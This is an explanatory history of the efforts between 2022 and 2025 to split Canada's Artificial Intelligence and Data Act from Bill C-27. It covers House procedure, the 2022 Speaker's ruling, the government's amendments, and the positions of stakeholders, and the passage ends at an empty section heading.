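# Efforts to split Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act from Bill C-27, 2022–2025

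## One bill with three acts, and the ruling that gave AIDA its own vote (June 2022 to April 2023)

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, in Canada's House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The bill died, still in committee, when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025. It would have enacted three acts. Two dealt with how businesses handle personal information, and the third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have been Canada's first law on AI. Opposition members of Parliament, civil-society groups and the country's largest business lobby asked the government to take AIDA out of the bill so that Parliament could study it and vote on it separately, but the government refused.

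Much of the dispute concerned procedure. A bill in the House of Commons goes through three readings, according to *Stages in the Legislative Process*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual. First reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill and, if they approve it, send it to a committee, which hears witnesses and then debates, amends and votes on each clause. A report stage and third reading follow, and then the bill goes to the Senate.

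The Liberals were also governing without a majority. The September 2021 election had given them 160 of the 338 seats, against 119 for the Conservatives, 32 for the Bloc Québécois, 25 for the New Democratic Party (NDP) and 2 for the Greens. They needed support from the Conservatives, the Bloc or the NDP to win a contested vote, and those three parties together could outvote them.

### What the three parts would have done

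Part 1 of the bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the existing federal law for businesses. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on the bill's consistency with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, describes a new power for the Privacy Commissioner to hold inquiries and an offence for companies that disobeyed the resulting orders. Andy Fillmore, parliamentary secretary to the industry minister, told the House that companies could rely on a new "legitimate interests" exception to consent and would have clearer rules for using de-identified data in research. Part 2 would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, whose only role would have been to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties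 under the CPPA.

The government had introduced earlier versions of these two acts in the House in November 2020 as Bill C-11, which died on the Order Paper (the House's list of pending business) in 2021 without reaching a second-reading vote. The *Bill C-27 summary* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted the new bill, presents the CPPA as a response to feedback on the earlier proposal. AIDA had no predecessor, and witnesses later complained that the government had consulted nobody before introducing it.

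AIDA defined an AI system broadly. As the law firm AHBL quotes it, the definition covered any technological system that processes data related to human activities, at least partly autonomously, through machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique", to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to assess whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they would also have had to take measures to reduce the risk of harm and biased output, report publicly on the system, and notify the minister when it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The law firm BLG (2022) lists the harms that would have triggered the duty to notify as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, and economic loss to an individual.

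The bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to regulations that did not yet exist. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, read the definition aloud in the House, according to the debate record on openparliament.ca. It described a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, later offered amendments on this and other points, but members voting at second reading had only the original wording.

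The same minister would have enforced the act. He could have ordered companies to produce records, published information about systems that posed a serious risk of harm, and ordered companies to publish information about their compliance. AIDA provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but that person would have been a senior official in the minister's department. The law firm Blakes described the commissioner's job as supporting the minister in enforcing the act. The Privacy Commissioner and the Tribunal, which would have dealt with companies under the CPPA, had no role under AIDA.

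The two regimes also differed on penalties. The CPPA capped administrative penalties in the statute itself, whereas AIDA left both the amounts and the process to cabinet regulations. AIDA was more specific about offences. Companies that broke its main requirements faced fines. A person could go to prison for building or using an AI system with personal information they knew or believed had been obtained through a crime, or for knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did. A further offence covered releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss.

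The law firm Michalsons notes that AIDA excluded government institutions and any AI product or service under the control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals-intelligence agency. Cabinet could have added other federal and provincial bodies to that list by regulation.

### The point of order

Second-reading debate opened on 4 November 2022. On 22 November Peter Julian, the NDP's House leader, asked the Speaker to let members vote on AIDA separately. He relied on Standing Order 69.1, which, according to the Library of Parliament, the House adopted in 2017 to deal with omnibus bills. The order (House of Commons, 2025) applies to a government bill that would repeal, amend or enact more than one act. The Speaker may put separate questions to a vote at second and third reading if "there is not a common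 element connecting the various provisions" or if the bill links unrelated matters. Each stage still has a single debate.

Julian argued, in the text on openparliament.ca, that Part 3 had a different purpose from Parts 1 and 2, and he read out the purpose clauses to show it. Part 1 set rules for protecting personal information, while Part 3 regulated international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and prohibited certain harmful conduct. He did not dispute that Parts 1 and 2 belonged together. He said the NDP agreed that Parliament had to regulate AI, but that AI was "its own beast in a way, and it should be studied and treated separately".

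One weakness in this case was that all three acts concerned digital technology, which was arguably a common element. Julian responded by citing a ruling of 1 March 2018, in which Speaker Geoff Regan held that the Speaker could divide the vote even when everything in a bill belonged to one policy area, if the initiatives were distinct enough to deserve separate decisions.

Andrew Scheer, the Conservative House leader, supported Julian the same day. In the 2018 case, on Bill C-69, Regan had kept an impact assessment act and an energy regulator act together for one vote because each referred repeatedly to the other's bodies and processes. Scheer had looked for similar cross-references in C-27. In his speech, on openparliament.ca, he told the House that Part 3 did not mention the Tribunal act and mentioned the CPPA only once, to borrow the definition of "personal information". He also urged the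 Speaker to read the rule generously, because the House had adopted it to let members show voters which parts of a large bill they supported and which they opposed.

The government replied on 23 November. According to the Speaker, the parliamentary secretary to the government House leader argued that privacy connected every part of the bill, and that the three acts formed one framework for protecting Canadians' privacy against the risks of AI. He also argued that existing privacy law could not provide that protection, and that dividing the bill would stop members from considering those risks as a whole.

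This argument has some merit. AIDA's offence of using illegally obtained personal information is a privacy protection by any ordinary reading, and it depends on the borrowed definition. But the last part of the reply was a stronger argument against splitting the bill in two, which the Speaker had no power to do, than against holding separate votes. Standing Order 69.1 divides the votes but keeps a single debate, so members would have considered the same risks together either way.

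In his ruling on 28 November, available on openparliament.ca, the Speaker agreed with the government that the three parts shared a broad theme, "the use and protection of personal information", but he did not think this justified a single vote. He found that Parts 1 and 2 were closely related but Part 3 was not, because its only cross-reference to them was a single shared definition. Quoting Regan, he asked whether the rule existed only for obviously unrelated matters or also to let members take a position on specific initiatives within a varied bill, and he took the second view. He ordered one vote on Parts 1 and 2 and another on Part 3. If the House defeated either, he would have the bill reprinted for the committee.

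Members who wanted to split the bill immediately saw that the ruling gave them little. May said that day, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, that a separate vote was not "good enough" because the committee might still be unable to set aside time and witnesses for AI alone. James Bezan, a Conservative, wanted to cut the bill into three and send the AI part to the ethics committee. Brian Masse, the NDP's critic on the bill, thought only the government could do that. "We are stuck with having a separate vote on artificial intelligence," he told the House, in the debate collected on openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* page.

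### Two votes with the same result

The votes came on 24 April 2023, after four more days of debate spread over five months. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* page lists both under the same title, with results of 205 to 109 and then 203 to 112. The ruling had fixed the order, so the first vote decided Parts 1 and 2 and the second decided Part 3 (AIDA). The Speaker's words on openparliament.ca confirm this, since he declared Part 3 carried after the second vote. He then sent the entire bill to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU).

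Julian and Scheer had asked for the freedom to vote differently on AIDA than on the rest of the bill, but no party used it. Openparliament.ca shows the Liberals, Bloc, NDP and Greens in favour and the Conservatives against in both votes. The totals changed slightly, mostly because two Conservatives who had missed the first vote were present for the second.

If the Bloc and the NDP had joined the Conservatives in voting against Part 3 on the second question, AIDA would have been defeated that day and the privacy acts would have gone to committee without it. But the NDP had said it wanted AIDA studied properly, and this would have killed the act, at least in this bill. Members who wanted AI regulation in a different bill had no way to vote for that.

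### What it takes to make two bills

After the votes, C-27 was still one bill before one committee. Committees consider clauses in their printed order unless they decide otherwise, which put AIDA last. INDU needed the House's permission to send the privacy acts back separately while it kept working on AIDA. Michael Walsh of the law firm Gowling WLG pointed out when the study was about to begin that the rules set no time limit on a committee's consideration of a government bill. INDU could have voted down AIDA's clauses one by one, but that would have removed the AI act without putting it anywhere else.

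A committee cannot split a bill in two unless the House gives it that power through a motion of instruction. A member cannot move the instruction while the House is still dealing with the bill at second reading. Speaker Lucien Lamoureux rejected an attempt to do so in 1969, over a bill to amend the Criminal Code, because the instruction has to wait until the committee has the bill, according to the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lucien Lamoureux*. So Masse was right at the time when he said in November 2022 that the opposition could not split C-27. From 24 April 2023, any member could try, with 48 hours' written notice, even after INDU had started work. In December 2024, Masse moved a motion asking the House to give INDU "the power to divide the bill" in two (openparliament.ca, 2024).

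An instruction on dividing a bill gives the committee the power to do so but does not require it. Speaker Peter Milliken applied this principle in 2009, when Libby Davies of the NDP moved to let a committee divide a climate bill and to set a reporting date for one of the halves. The government objected that the deadline made the instruction mandatory. Milliken disagreed, according to the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken*, because the deadline would bind the committee only if it chose to divide the bill. Supporters of splitting C-27 therefore had to win in both the House and INDU. A Speaker can refuse an instruction if the bill "does not lend itself to such division", but that would have been hard to say of C-27 after the ruling of November 2022.

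The larger obstacle was the limited time for debate. An opposition member moves an instruction of this kind during Routine Proceedings, the part of the day for reports, petitions and similar business, and members may debate and amend it. If they haven't finished when the time runs out, Standing Order 66 transfers the motion to Government Orders, where, according to the manual, the time for resuming debate "is left to the pleasure of the government". By the time Milliken ruled on Davies's motion, three weeks after she moved it, the Order Paper listed it as Government Business No. 6. A government that opposes a split can leave the motion there, even if a majority of members would vote for it.

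Motions to adopt a committee's report have better protection. They come to a vote after at most three hours of debate, and if something interrupts that debate, the House must return to it within ten sitting days. A committee may ask the House for an instruction, so a request from INDU in a report would apparently have had a guaranteed vote. But a majority of the committee would first have had to support the request.

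The government also controlled when the session ended. Prorogation, which the Crown orders on the prime minister's advice, closes a session of Parliament without an election. According to the House of Commons' *The Parliamentary Cycle*, committees then stop work, and government bills that have not received royal assent die, whatever stage they have reached. The House can restore such a bill at the same stage by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion. Otherwise a minister has to introduce a new bill. The Office of the Speaker's *Prorogation* (2025) notice repeated these rules on 6 January 2025, the day C-27 died under them. The privacy acts were then still in the same committee as AIDA, 20 months after the House had approved them in a separate vote.

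## The government's amendments and the first motions to divide the bill (June to December 2023)

### Three bills instead of one

On 15 June 2023, less than two months after C-27 reached committee and before INDU had begun its study, Conservative MP Ryan Williams moved Motion 426, an instruction from the House that would have let the committee divide the bill into three. According to the motion's text on openparliament.ca, C-27A would have contained the CPPA, C-27B the Tribunal act and C-27C AIDA.

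Williams wanted committee members to study and vote on each part separately, and he called the AI part "the most flawed". Most of his speech was about AI in general, including *The Matrix*, job losses, biased facial recognition and his use of ChatGPT for the speech. He gave no specific reason why the Tribunal needed its own bill.

Rick Perkins, the Conservative industry critic, made a more detailed case, recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. He objected that the CPPA's purpose clause gave companies' need for data the same weight as people's privacy, and that its "legitimate interest" exception let companies avoid asking for consent. Only three of the Tribunal's six members would have needed any background in privacy law, and the law firms he had talked to disagreed about whether the Tribunal would speed up or slow down cases.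 AIDA, he said, had nothing to do with the other two parts. It would have let one minister define what the act regulated, decide who had broken the rules and fine them. He thought the government would pass more of its legislation if it introduced such measures separately.

Much of this was an argument for amending the bill, which INDU could do without dividing it. Giving the Tribunal its own bill could also have caused trouble, because the CPPA's rules on appeals and penalties would have needed rewriting if Parliament had passed C-27A but not C-27B. The case for separating AIDA was stronger, and the Speaker had accepted a version of it in 2022.

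Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, called the motion a filibuster. He said three bills would give the Conservatives more to obstruct than one, and that they were already stopping the House from finishing a child-care bill that needed about 20 more minutes. He had some grounds for suspicion. The House had spent three hours that day on a committee report about victims of crime, the summer break was days away, and the Conservatives had voted against C-27 at second reading. Perkins replied that the government had left the bill untouched for months after introducing it and could hardly complain now about a lack of time. They may both have been right, since the motion could use up an afternoon and still be the only way to divide the bill.

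Yves Perron of the Bloc also thought the motion was a stunt, although he understood the argument for dividing the bill. He said the decision was up to the committee, "which is sovereign". INDU could organize its hearings as it liked, but under the House of Commons manual it needed the House's permission to divide the bill. A member who wanted INDU to decide therefore had a good reason to vote for Motion 426.

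The House moved on to members' statements at 2 p.m., after about 40 minutes, without voting on the motion. Under the rules on instructions, only the government could then bring it back.

### Eight amendments without a text

Champagne appeared before INDU on 26 September 2023, at the start of its study, and announced eight amendments. Three concerned the CPPA: a fundamental right to privacy, stronger protection for children, and more flexibility for the Privacy Commissioner to reach compliance agreements with companies. The other five concerned AIDA. On 28 September the committee ordered him to produce the amendments he had described.

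On 3 October Champagne sent an overview of the amendments and wrote that his officials were still working with the Department of Justice on the drafting. At the 17 October meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Perkins compared this letter with the minister's September testimony (*Evidence*, 2023). Champagne had told members in September that the government would strengthen and clarify the role of the AI and Data Commissioner, whereas in the letter he wrote that it "would support amendments" to do so.

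The dispute mattered because dozens of witnesses were preparing to comment on clauses that the minister intended to replace. When Perkins asked how the fundamental right to privacy would appear in the CPPA, Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, could tell him only where the word "fundamental" would probably go. Perkins wanted to know whether the right would outweigh a company's need for data or only be weighed alongside it, which depended on the exact wording. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, thought the overview was more informative than "the legalese of actual amendments". That may be true for a general reader, but lawyers and regulators had to advise on the legal text.

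Perkins moved that the committee demand the drafts and the minister's speaking notes, summon the deputy minister, and suspend all meetings on C-27 until everything had arrived. Turnbull tried to adjourn the debate and lost, 6 to 5. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc considered the request for the drafts legitimate but would not support stopping the study, so Williams proposed dropping the suspension, and the committee agreed, 6 to 5. Brian Masse of the NDP then reduced the motion to one demand, for the draft text of the privacy amendments by 20 October, and the committee adopted it 11 to 0. That deadline was one day after the Privacy Commissioner was due to testify. The AIDA text could come later, when the hearings turned to AI.

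Masse blamed the problems on the bill's structure. He said that putting three acts together had been "a critical error" and that the privacy part should have been separate legislation. INDU was already treating it that way to some extent, since members had agreed to hear privacy witnesses before AI witnesses. But nobody in that debate moved that INDU ask the House for the power to divide the bill. The opposition might well have had the votes to pass such a motion, since the 6 to 5 votes suggest that the Conservatives, the Bloc and the NDP could outvote the Liberals in committee when they agreed. A request in a committee report would also have had better protection in the House than a motion like Williams's.

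### What the AIDA amendments would have changed

Champagne sent the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, 17 months after introducing the bill. The guide attached to his letter grouped the changes into five areas (ISED, 2023).

The biggest change concerned high-impact systems. Instead of leaving the criteria to regulations, the amended act would have looked at a system's intended use and checked it against a schedule of seven classes:

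1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, what kind, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people (except to confirm their identity with their consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
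5. health care and emergency services, except for uses that already fall under the rules for medical devices;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case;
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation. It would have had to consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, who would suffer it, and whether other laws already dealt with it adequately. The last two classes covered systems used by courts and police, although AIDA did not apply to government institutions. ISED explained that private companies build many of these systems, and AIDA would apply to those companies.

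Elizabeth May had asked in the House when members would know what the bill meant. The schedule answered much of that question by showing which systems the act would cover. It was much less clear what the owners of those systems would have to do, because six of the eight requirements for releasing a high-impact system referred directly to regulations that the government had not yet written.

To bring AIDA closer to international practice, the government rewrote its definition of an AI system along the lines of a new one from the OECD. The rewritten definition dropped the list of techniques and described an AI system as one that uses a model to make inferences in order to generate output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. As in the European Union's AI Act, the duties would begin when someone put a system on the market or into use, so researchers would not have to show compliance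 during development. A substantially changed system would count as a new one, and whoever controlled the changes would be responsible for it.

The original bill had placed its duties on "persons responsible" for a system, and developers worried about being held responsible for what customers did later. Perkins told INDU that an academic could go to jail because a company had commercialized their work years afterwards. He was exaggerating, because the offences carrying prison terms required knowledge or recklessness, but the worry about unclear roles was reasonable. The amendments gave separate duties to those who supply a machine learning model for a high-impact system, those who put the finished system on the market and those who run it. Anyone running a system who had reason to believe that an earlier company had not met its obligations would also have had to make sure that they were met.

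The amendments added a category for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which the original bill lacked. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable harms, take steps to reduce them and test whether those steps worked. It would also have had to make its "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognize the output as AI-generated, using free software if necessary. ISED chose the "best efforts" standard because watermarking technology was still unfinished. An outside assessor would then have had to check the company's compliance, a step the amendments did not require before the release of a high-impact system. If people might reasonably mistake an AI system of any category for a human being, it would have had to tell them promptly that it was not one.

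The fifth area was enforcement. Critics had objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it. Under the amendments, the AI and Data Commissioner, not the minister, would have investigated companies. The commissioner could have demanded their internal policies, entered business premises, tested systems and ordered audits. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing.

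This was a real but incomplete transfer of power. The commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a system or shut it down. The minister would also have exercised the commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant, and so could have kept all of them by never filling it.

### A hiring tool under the two versions

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It licenses the underlying model from another developer and sells the tool to a chain of shops, which runs it.

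Under the original text, whoever was responsible for the tool would have had to decide whether it was high-impact, but the act gave no criteria for deciding. If it was, the act's general duties would have applied, but it was unclear how the three companies should share them.

Under the amended text, the tool clearly falls into the first class. The model developer must take measures on its training data and on the risk of biased output, and pass on a "model card", a document describing the model. The software company must assess the risks of the intended use and other foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight, check that the model met its own requirements, and write a manual. The chain must keep monitoring for bias, have people oversee the tool, let users comment on its performance, and publish a plain-language account of how it uses the tool. Both the software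 company and the chain also need a written accountability framework, scaled to their size and to the risk, setting out who is responsible for what.

The amended version is clearly better for applicants, with one possible exception. The duty to stop using a system and report to the commissioner applied to "serious harm", and ISED's examples were death and bodily harm. The original duty to notify had covered material harm, which included economic loss. If the tool kept ranking qualified women too low, the companies might have breached their duties on bias without having to report an incident.

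### The case for speed

In his letter, Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal" to pass AIDA now. Otherwise, he argued, AI would remain unregulated in Canada for many more years, and once the technology was everywhere it would be hard to change people's expectations or undo the harm. He also argued that uncertainty about future rules would put off investors. He had announced a code of conduct for advanced generative AI the day after his September appearance, but it was voluntary. Lamoureux made a similar case for the privacy acts, arguing that the existing law dated from before the iPhone and Facebook and that companies now collected personal data through every restaurant and airline app.

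The concern about time was serious and gave the government a practical reason to keep one bill. Each half of a divided bill would have needed its own report stage, third reading and passage through the Senate. Opponents would have had twice as many opportunities to delay or defeat the legislation in a minority Parliament where the largest opposition party was already using the rules to slow government business. If ministers thought AIDA would not pass on its own, it made sense to keep it attached to a privacy reform that more members wanted.

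The government did not show that AIDA and the privacy acts needed each other to work. Champagne asked INDU to review the amendments together because they were "substantial and interlinked", but he was referring to the AIDA amendments, which would have stayed together after a split. A hiring tool would fall under both AIDA and privacy law because it processes applicants' personal information, but ISED's guide presented AIDA as filling gaps in existing laws, including PIPEDA. The new information-sharing provisions mentioned the Privacy Commissioner, but they also mentioned seven other authorities, including the competition and broadcasting regulators and the ministers of health and transport, and no one proposed putting all their statutes in the same bill.

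The government's own delays also weakened its case for urgency. It had waited more than four months to open second-reading debate, and INDU had been hearing witnesses for weeks before it saw the text of the AIDA amendments. Champagne could fairly answer that he had spent some of that time listening to criticism and acting on it.

### Two bills, and a vote on adjourning

On 30 November, two days after Champagne's letter, Williams tried again to divide the bill. His new proposal kept the privacy and Tribunal acts together as C-27A and put only AIDA in C-27B, which avoided the main problem with Motion 426. He also gave a new reason for the split. In the speech on openparliament.ca, he said that AIDA was holding up "the better part of the bill" and that separating it could save the privacy reform. But he also said that AIDA "really needs to be scrapped", so a Liberal who wanted an AI law had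 little reason to trust him to divide the bill.

Michelle Rempel Garner, who seconded the motion, pointed out that ChatGPT had come out exactly a year earlier, after the government had written AIDA. She said debating AIDA now was like debating rules for scribes after the invention of the printing press. She wanted the government to start again, consult properly and coordinate with other countries. Her criticism was fair for the bill as introduced, but neither she nor Williams mentioned the amendments of two days before, which included new duties for systems like ChatGPT.

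She finished by asking for a vote on the split, and then moved "That the debate be now adjourned". The House defeated that motion, in Vote 463, by 203 to 112. The names in the House of Commons' *Journals* (2023) give this breakdown:

| | For adjourning | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 110 | 1 |
| Liberals | 0 | 149 |
| Bloc Québécois | 0 | 29 |
| NDP | 0 | 22 |
| Greens | 1 | 0 |
| Independents | 1 | 2 |

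Members were voting on whether to adjourn debate on dividing the bill, not on whether to divide it. Masse, who had told INDU six weeks earlier that the legislation should have been separate, voted against adjourning.

When Lamoureux accused the Conservatives of playing games, Rempel Garner told him that he did not understand the vote. She said that adjourning would have ended the debate "so the question could have been put to the House", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. Under the rules, however, adjourning would have moved the instruction to Government Orders, giving control of it to the government, which least wanted a vote on it. The procedure for forcing a decision is the previous question, "That this question be now put", which the House of Commons' *Debate and Voting* lists separately.

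An hour earlier, Williams himself had distinguished between adjourning a debate and voting. He complained that the Liberals and the NDP had shut down that morning's debate on the merger of two banks, RBC and HSBC, by adjourning it when there should have been a vote.

Rempel Garner may have made a mistake, but Lamoureux's suspicion was understandable, because the recorded vote took about 45 minutes and the government was waiting to introduce a bill to carry out its fall economic statement. A few minutes after the result, Lamoureux moved that the House proceed to the orders of the day, meaning government business. The motion carried by 171 to 145. The Liberals and all but one of the New Democrats who voted supported it, and the Conservatives and the Bloc opposed it. The NDP had asked for a separate vote on AIDA in 2022, but its votes helped to end the debate before the House could decide on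 a separate bill. Daniel Blaikie, the only New Democrat to speak in the debate, had asked about people's control over their banking data and did not mention the split.

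## What civil society, industry and other witnesses asked for (September 2023 to April 2024)

Outside the House, critics of the combined bill asked for three different things. Some wanted separate hearings, which INDU could arrange by itself, so that witnesses could discuss AI without using up time meant for privacy. Some wanted a separate bill, which needed the House's permission and then a vote in INDU. Others wanted the government to withdraw AIDA, consult the public and write a new act. A separate bill alone would have left AIDA's text unchanged, and withdrawal would have helped the last group only if the government then held the consultation and wrote the new act.

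### The open letters

The first of three open letters, OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), went to Champagne on 25 September 2023, the day before he announced his amendments. Its 45 signatories were 26 individuals, most of them academics, and 19 organizations, including the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and both Canadian sections of Amnesty International.

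They wanted AIDA out of C-27 because they thought it was too poorly developed for a committee to study, and because INDU needed the time to study the privacy acts, which they were also worried about. They argued that Canada could still have AI rules in effect by 2025, as ISED planned, because improving AIDA would not require starting from scratch. This was optimistic, since a new bill would have had to pass both Houses, and Ryan Turnbull, by then Champagne's parliamentary secretary, later told INDU that consultations on the regulations alone would take two years, according to openparliament.ca.

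If the government refused, the signatories wanted AIDA to recognize privacy as a human right, define its main terms, cover government and security agencies, and have a regulator outside ISED. They also warned that many "lower impact" systems could together do serious harm even if none of them met the threshold for regulation.

INDU had already partly separated the hearings by taking privacy witnesses first and AI witnesses last. On 28 November, Perkins reminded the committee that it had also added six weeks to the study and expected to receive the text of the AIDA amendments before the AI part began, according to the House of Commons transcript.

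Many organizations cared about both halves of C-27 but appeared only once. On 2 November, Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia called AIDA "frankly undercooked" and asked members to take it out of the bill, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 094* (2023). He had five minutes for his opening statement and said he couldn't do justice to both halves. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association referred members to a written submission for several of his objections to AIDA. Neither had seen the text of the amendments, which came out 26 days later.

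The second letter, dated 14 December, addressed this problem. Twelve organizations and 18 individuals sent *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (British Columbia Civil Liberties Association [BCCLA], 2023) to INDU's chair, Joël Lightbound. The letter asked INDU to restart the AIDA hearings, hold them separately and invite earlier witnesses back. It also asked INDU to recommend a full public consultation, not led by ISED alone, followed by a substantial redraft. It criticized the decision to combine the acts but did not ask for a motion to divide the bill.

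The case for inviting witnesses back was strong, because the minister had since proposed to replace much of what they had commented on. But the letter's claim that no witness had been able to comment on the new proposals was overstated, because Alexandre Shee, an AI executive and lawyer, had discussed them before INDU a week earlier.

By 1 March 2024, the deadline for briefs, some of the signatories were preparing for the bill to go ahead. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) still called for AIDA to be split off and redrafted, but it offered amendments "if the Committee insists on pressing forward". It compared AIDA to an unsafe aircraft that at least needed patches, landing wheels and a toolkit for mid-air repairs. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, had founded the Centre for Digital Rights.

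People who wanted a new act also proposed extensive changes to this one, which they considered the minimum. A parliamentary committee would review the act within a year and every three years after that, and the minister would have 90 days to answer each review with a plan for fixing any problems. The AI and Data Commissioner would become an independent officer of Parliament, take over enforcement from the minister and receive complaints from the public. Human rights would take precedence over commercial interests, and every AI system would need a human rights assessment, with the depth depending on the risk. The changes would also remove the exemption for private technology under the control of security agencies.

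The third letter, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), came on 24 April from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition concerned with the effects of national security laws. Its signatories, 24 organizations and 34 individuals, made the most complete demand of the three letters. They called on Champagne to split AIDA from C-27, withdraw it from Parliament, consult widely and reintroduce it in revised form. They did not blame INDU, which they said had faced a "perhaps impossible" task.

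This group was broader than before and included the National Union of Public and General Employees, a federation of Quebec teachers, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (a think tank), a marketing association and a firearms research group. They admitted that their objections to AIDA's content varied, but they all thought the consultation had been inadequate. They might have found it harder to agree on a new act than on withdrawing AIDA.

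### Business wanted a different AI law

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, whose network represents about 200,000 businesses, made a milder proposal in September 2023. It suggested that Parliament consider removing AIDA from the bill so that the government could consult more fully on it. In a letter to INDU dated 13 February 2024, *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry to refine the legislation*, the Chamber mentioned this advice but asked only for more consultations and hearings on AIDA. It described the privacy and Tribunal acts as ready to proceed, whereas the civil-society groups thought those acts put corporate interests first.

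The Chamber's letter repeated several passages of the December civil-society letter almost word for word, including the warning that AIDA could pass "without proper consultation, informed discussion, or fair expectations for feedback". But the two sides wanted consultation to lead to very different laws. In a 1 March brief, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to remove content moderation from the high-impact classes, limit the class on services to government services, and narrow the special duties for general-purpose systems. It worried that Canada would regulate more heavily than its trading partners. Balsillie and colleagues wanted human rights assessments even for AI systems that were not high-impact. Both sides agreed that the commissioner should be independent of ISED.

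The Chamber also complained that INDU had held only five hearings after the AIDA amendments, and that businesses had been able to testify only on 7 February. Neither point was quite right. INDU heard witnesses on AIDA on at least six days after the amendments, counting the final hearing on 14 February. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists the head of AlayaCare, a Canadian home-care software company, as a witness on 5 December. The co-chief executive of AltaML, a Canadian AI company, appeared on 29 January, according to openparliament.ca.

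The Chamber had a better argument for hearing from businesses that use AI without developing it. Amazon and Microsoft also urged INDU to hear from other industries. Champagne's office replied that the committee had heard more than 100 witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions, according to Global News' *Canadian businesses concerned AI bill moving forward without their testimony* (2024). INDU planned to start amending the bill in April without hearing further witnesses.

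The four technology companies that testified on 7 February took no position on splitting the bill, and no member asked them about it. According to INDU's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), representatives of Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft said the government had not consulted their companies before introducing C-27. Google's representative said that, to her knowledge, the government had not consulted Google either.

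The companies disagreed about what should happen next. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services called it "a bit of a fool's errand" to regulate every use of AI in one law, and preferred to leave more to existing regulators such as Health Canada. Google wanted amendments and close coordination with other countries. Microsoft thought the right amendments could make AIDA work, but its representative, Amanda Craig, objected that the act would treat a system for planning delivery routes like one for approving mortgages. The new schedule of high-impact systems had no class for delivery routes, although its wording on services was broad and general-purpose systems had separate duties.

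Meta's Rachel Curran, by contrast, thought the original bill was "pretty good" and agreed that Parliament should act quickly. She objected mainly to Champagne's amendments, especially those on content ranking and general-purpose systems, and said that Meta might not launch some products in Canada if the standard was too strict. Meta preferred the original bill, which left most of the rules to regulations, an approach the September letter had criticized as undemocratic.

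After two hours of testimony, Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc asked whether the witnesses were just finding a clever way to say that the companies wanted no regulation. Foster said they were not, and suggested that the government could often act faster by using existing laws.

### First Nations and unions

The Assembly of First Nations (AFN), a national organization representing First Nations, had the more basic objection that the government had not consulted it before or after introducing the bill. It told INDU this in an October 2023 brief, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*. The AFN wanted nation-to-nation consultation and the free, prior and informed consent of First Nations or, failing that, a guarantee that the act could not reduce their rights. It was concerned about First Nations' control over their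 own data and about AI systems that would repeat the racial profiling their members already faced in banking, health care and criminal justice.

Splitting the bill would not have answered this objection. Balsillie and colleagues said the government had failed to consult Indigenous peoples on any part of C-27, so the privacy acts would have had the same problem on their own. Champagne said he took the AFN's concerns "very seriously" and would reach out to First Nations, but he saw no need to redraft the bill. INDU did not publish the AFN's brief until 13 February 2024, according to ICLMG's letter. The committee held its last hearing with witnesses the next day.

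Unions were closer to the civil-society position. In *Recommendations on Canada’s first legislation addressing artificial intelligence* (2024), the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, which represents more than 25,000 federal employees, asked INDU to treat AIDA as a standalone act and invite earlier witnesses back. It argued that witnesses had too little time to cover both privacy and AI.

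The amended act would have covered AI used for decisions such as hiring and firing, but the union also worried about systems that employers use to push people to work harder. It wanted AIDA to apply to federal departments too. The government had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2022, yet the public could find only 14 of the impact assessments required by its directive on automated decisions. The directive does not cover every use of AI, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but 14 is still very few.

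### The 300 meetings

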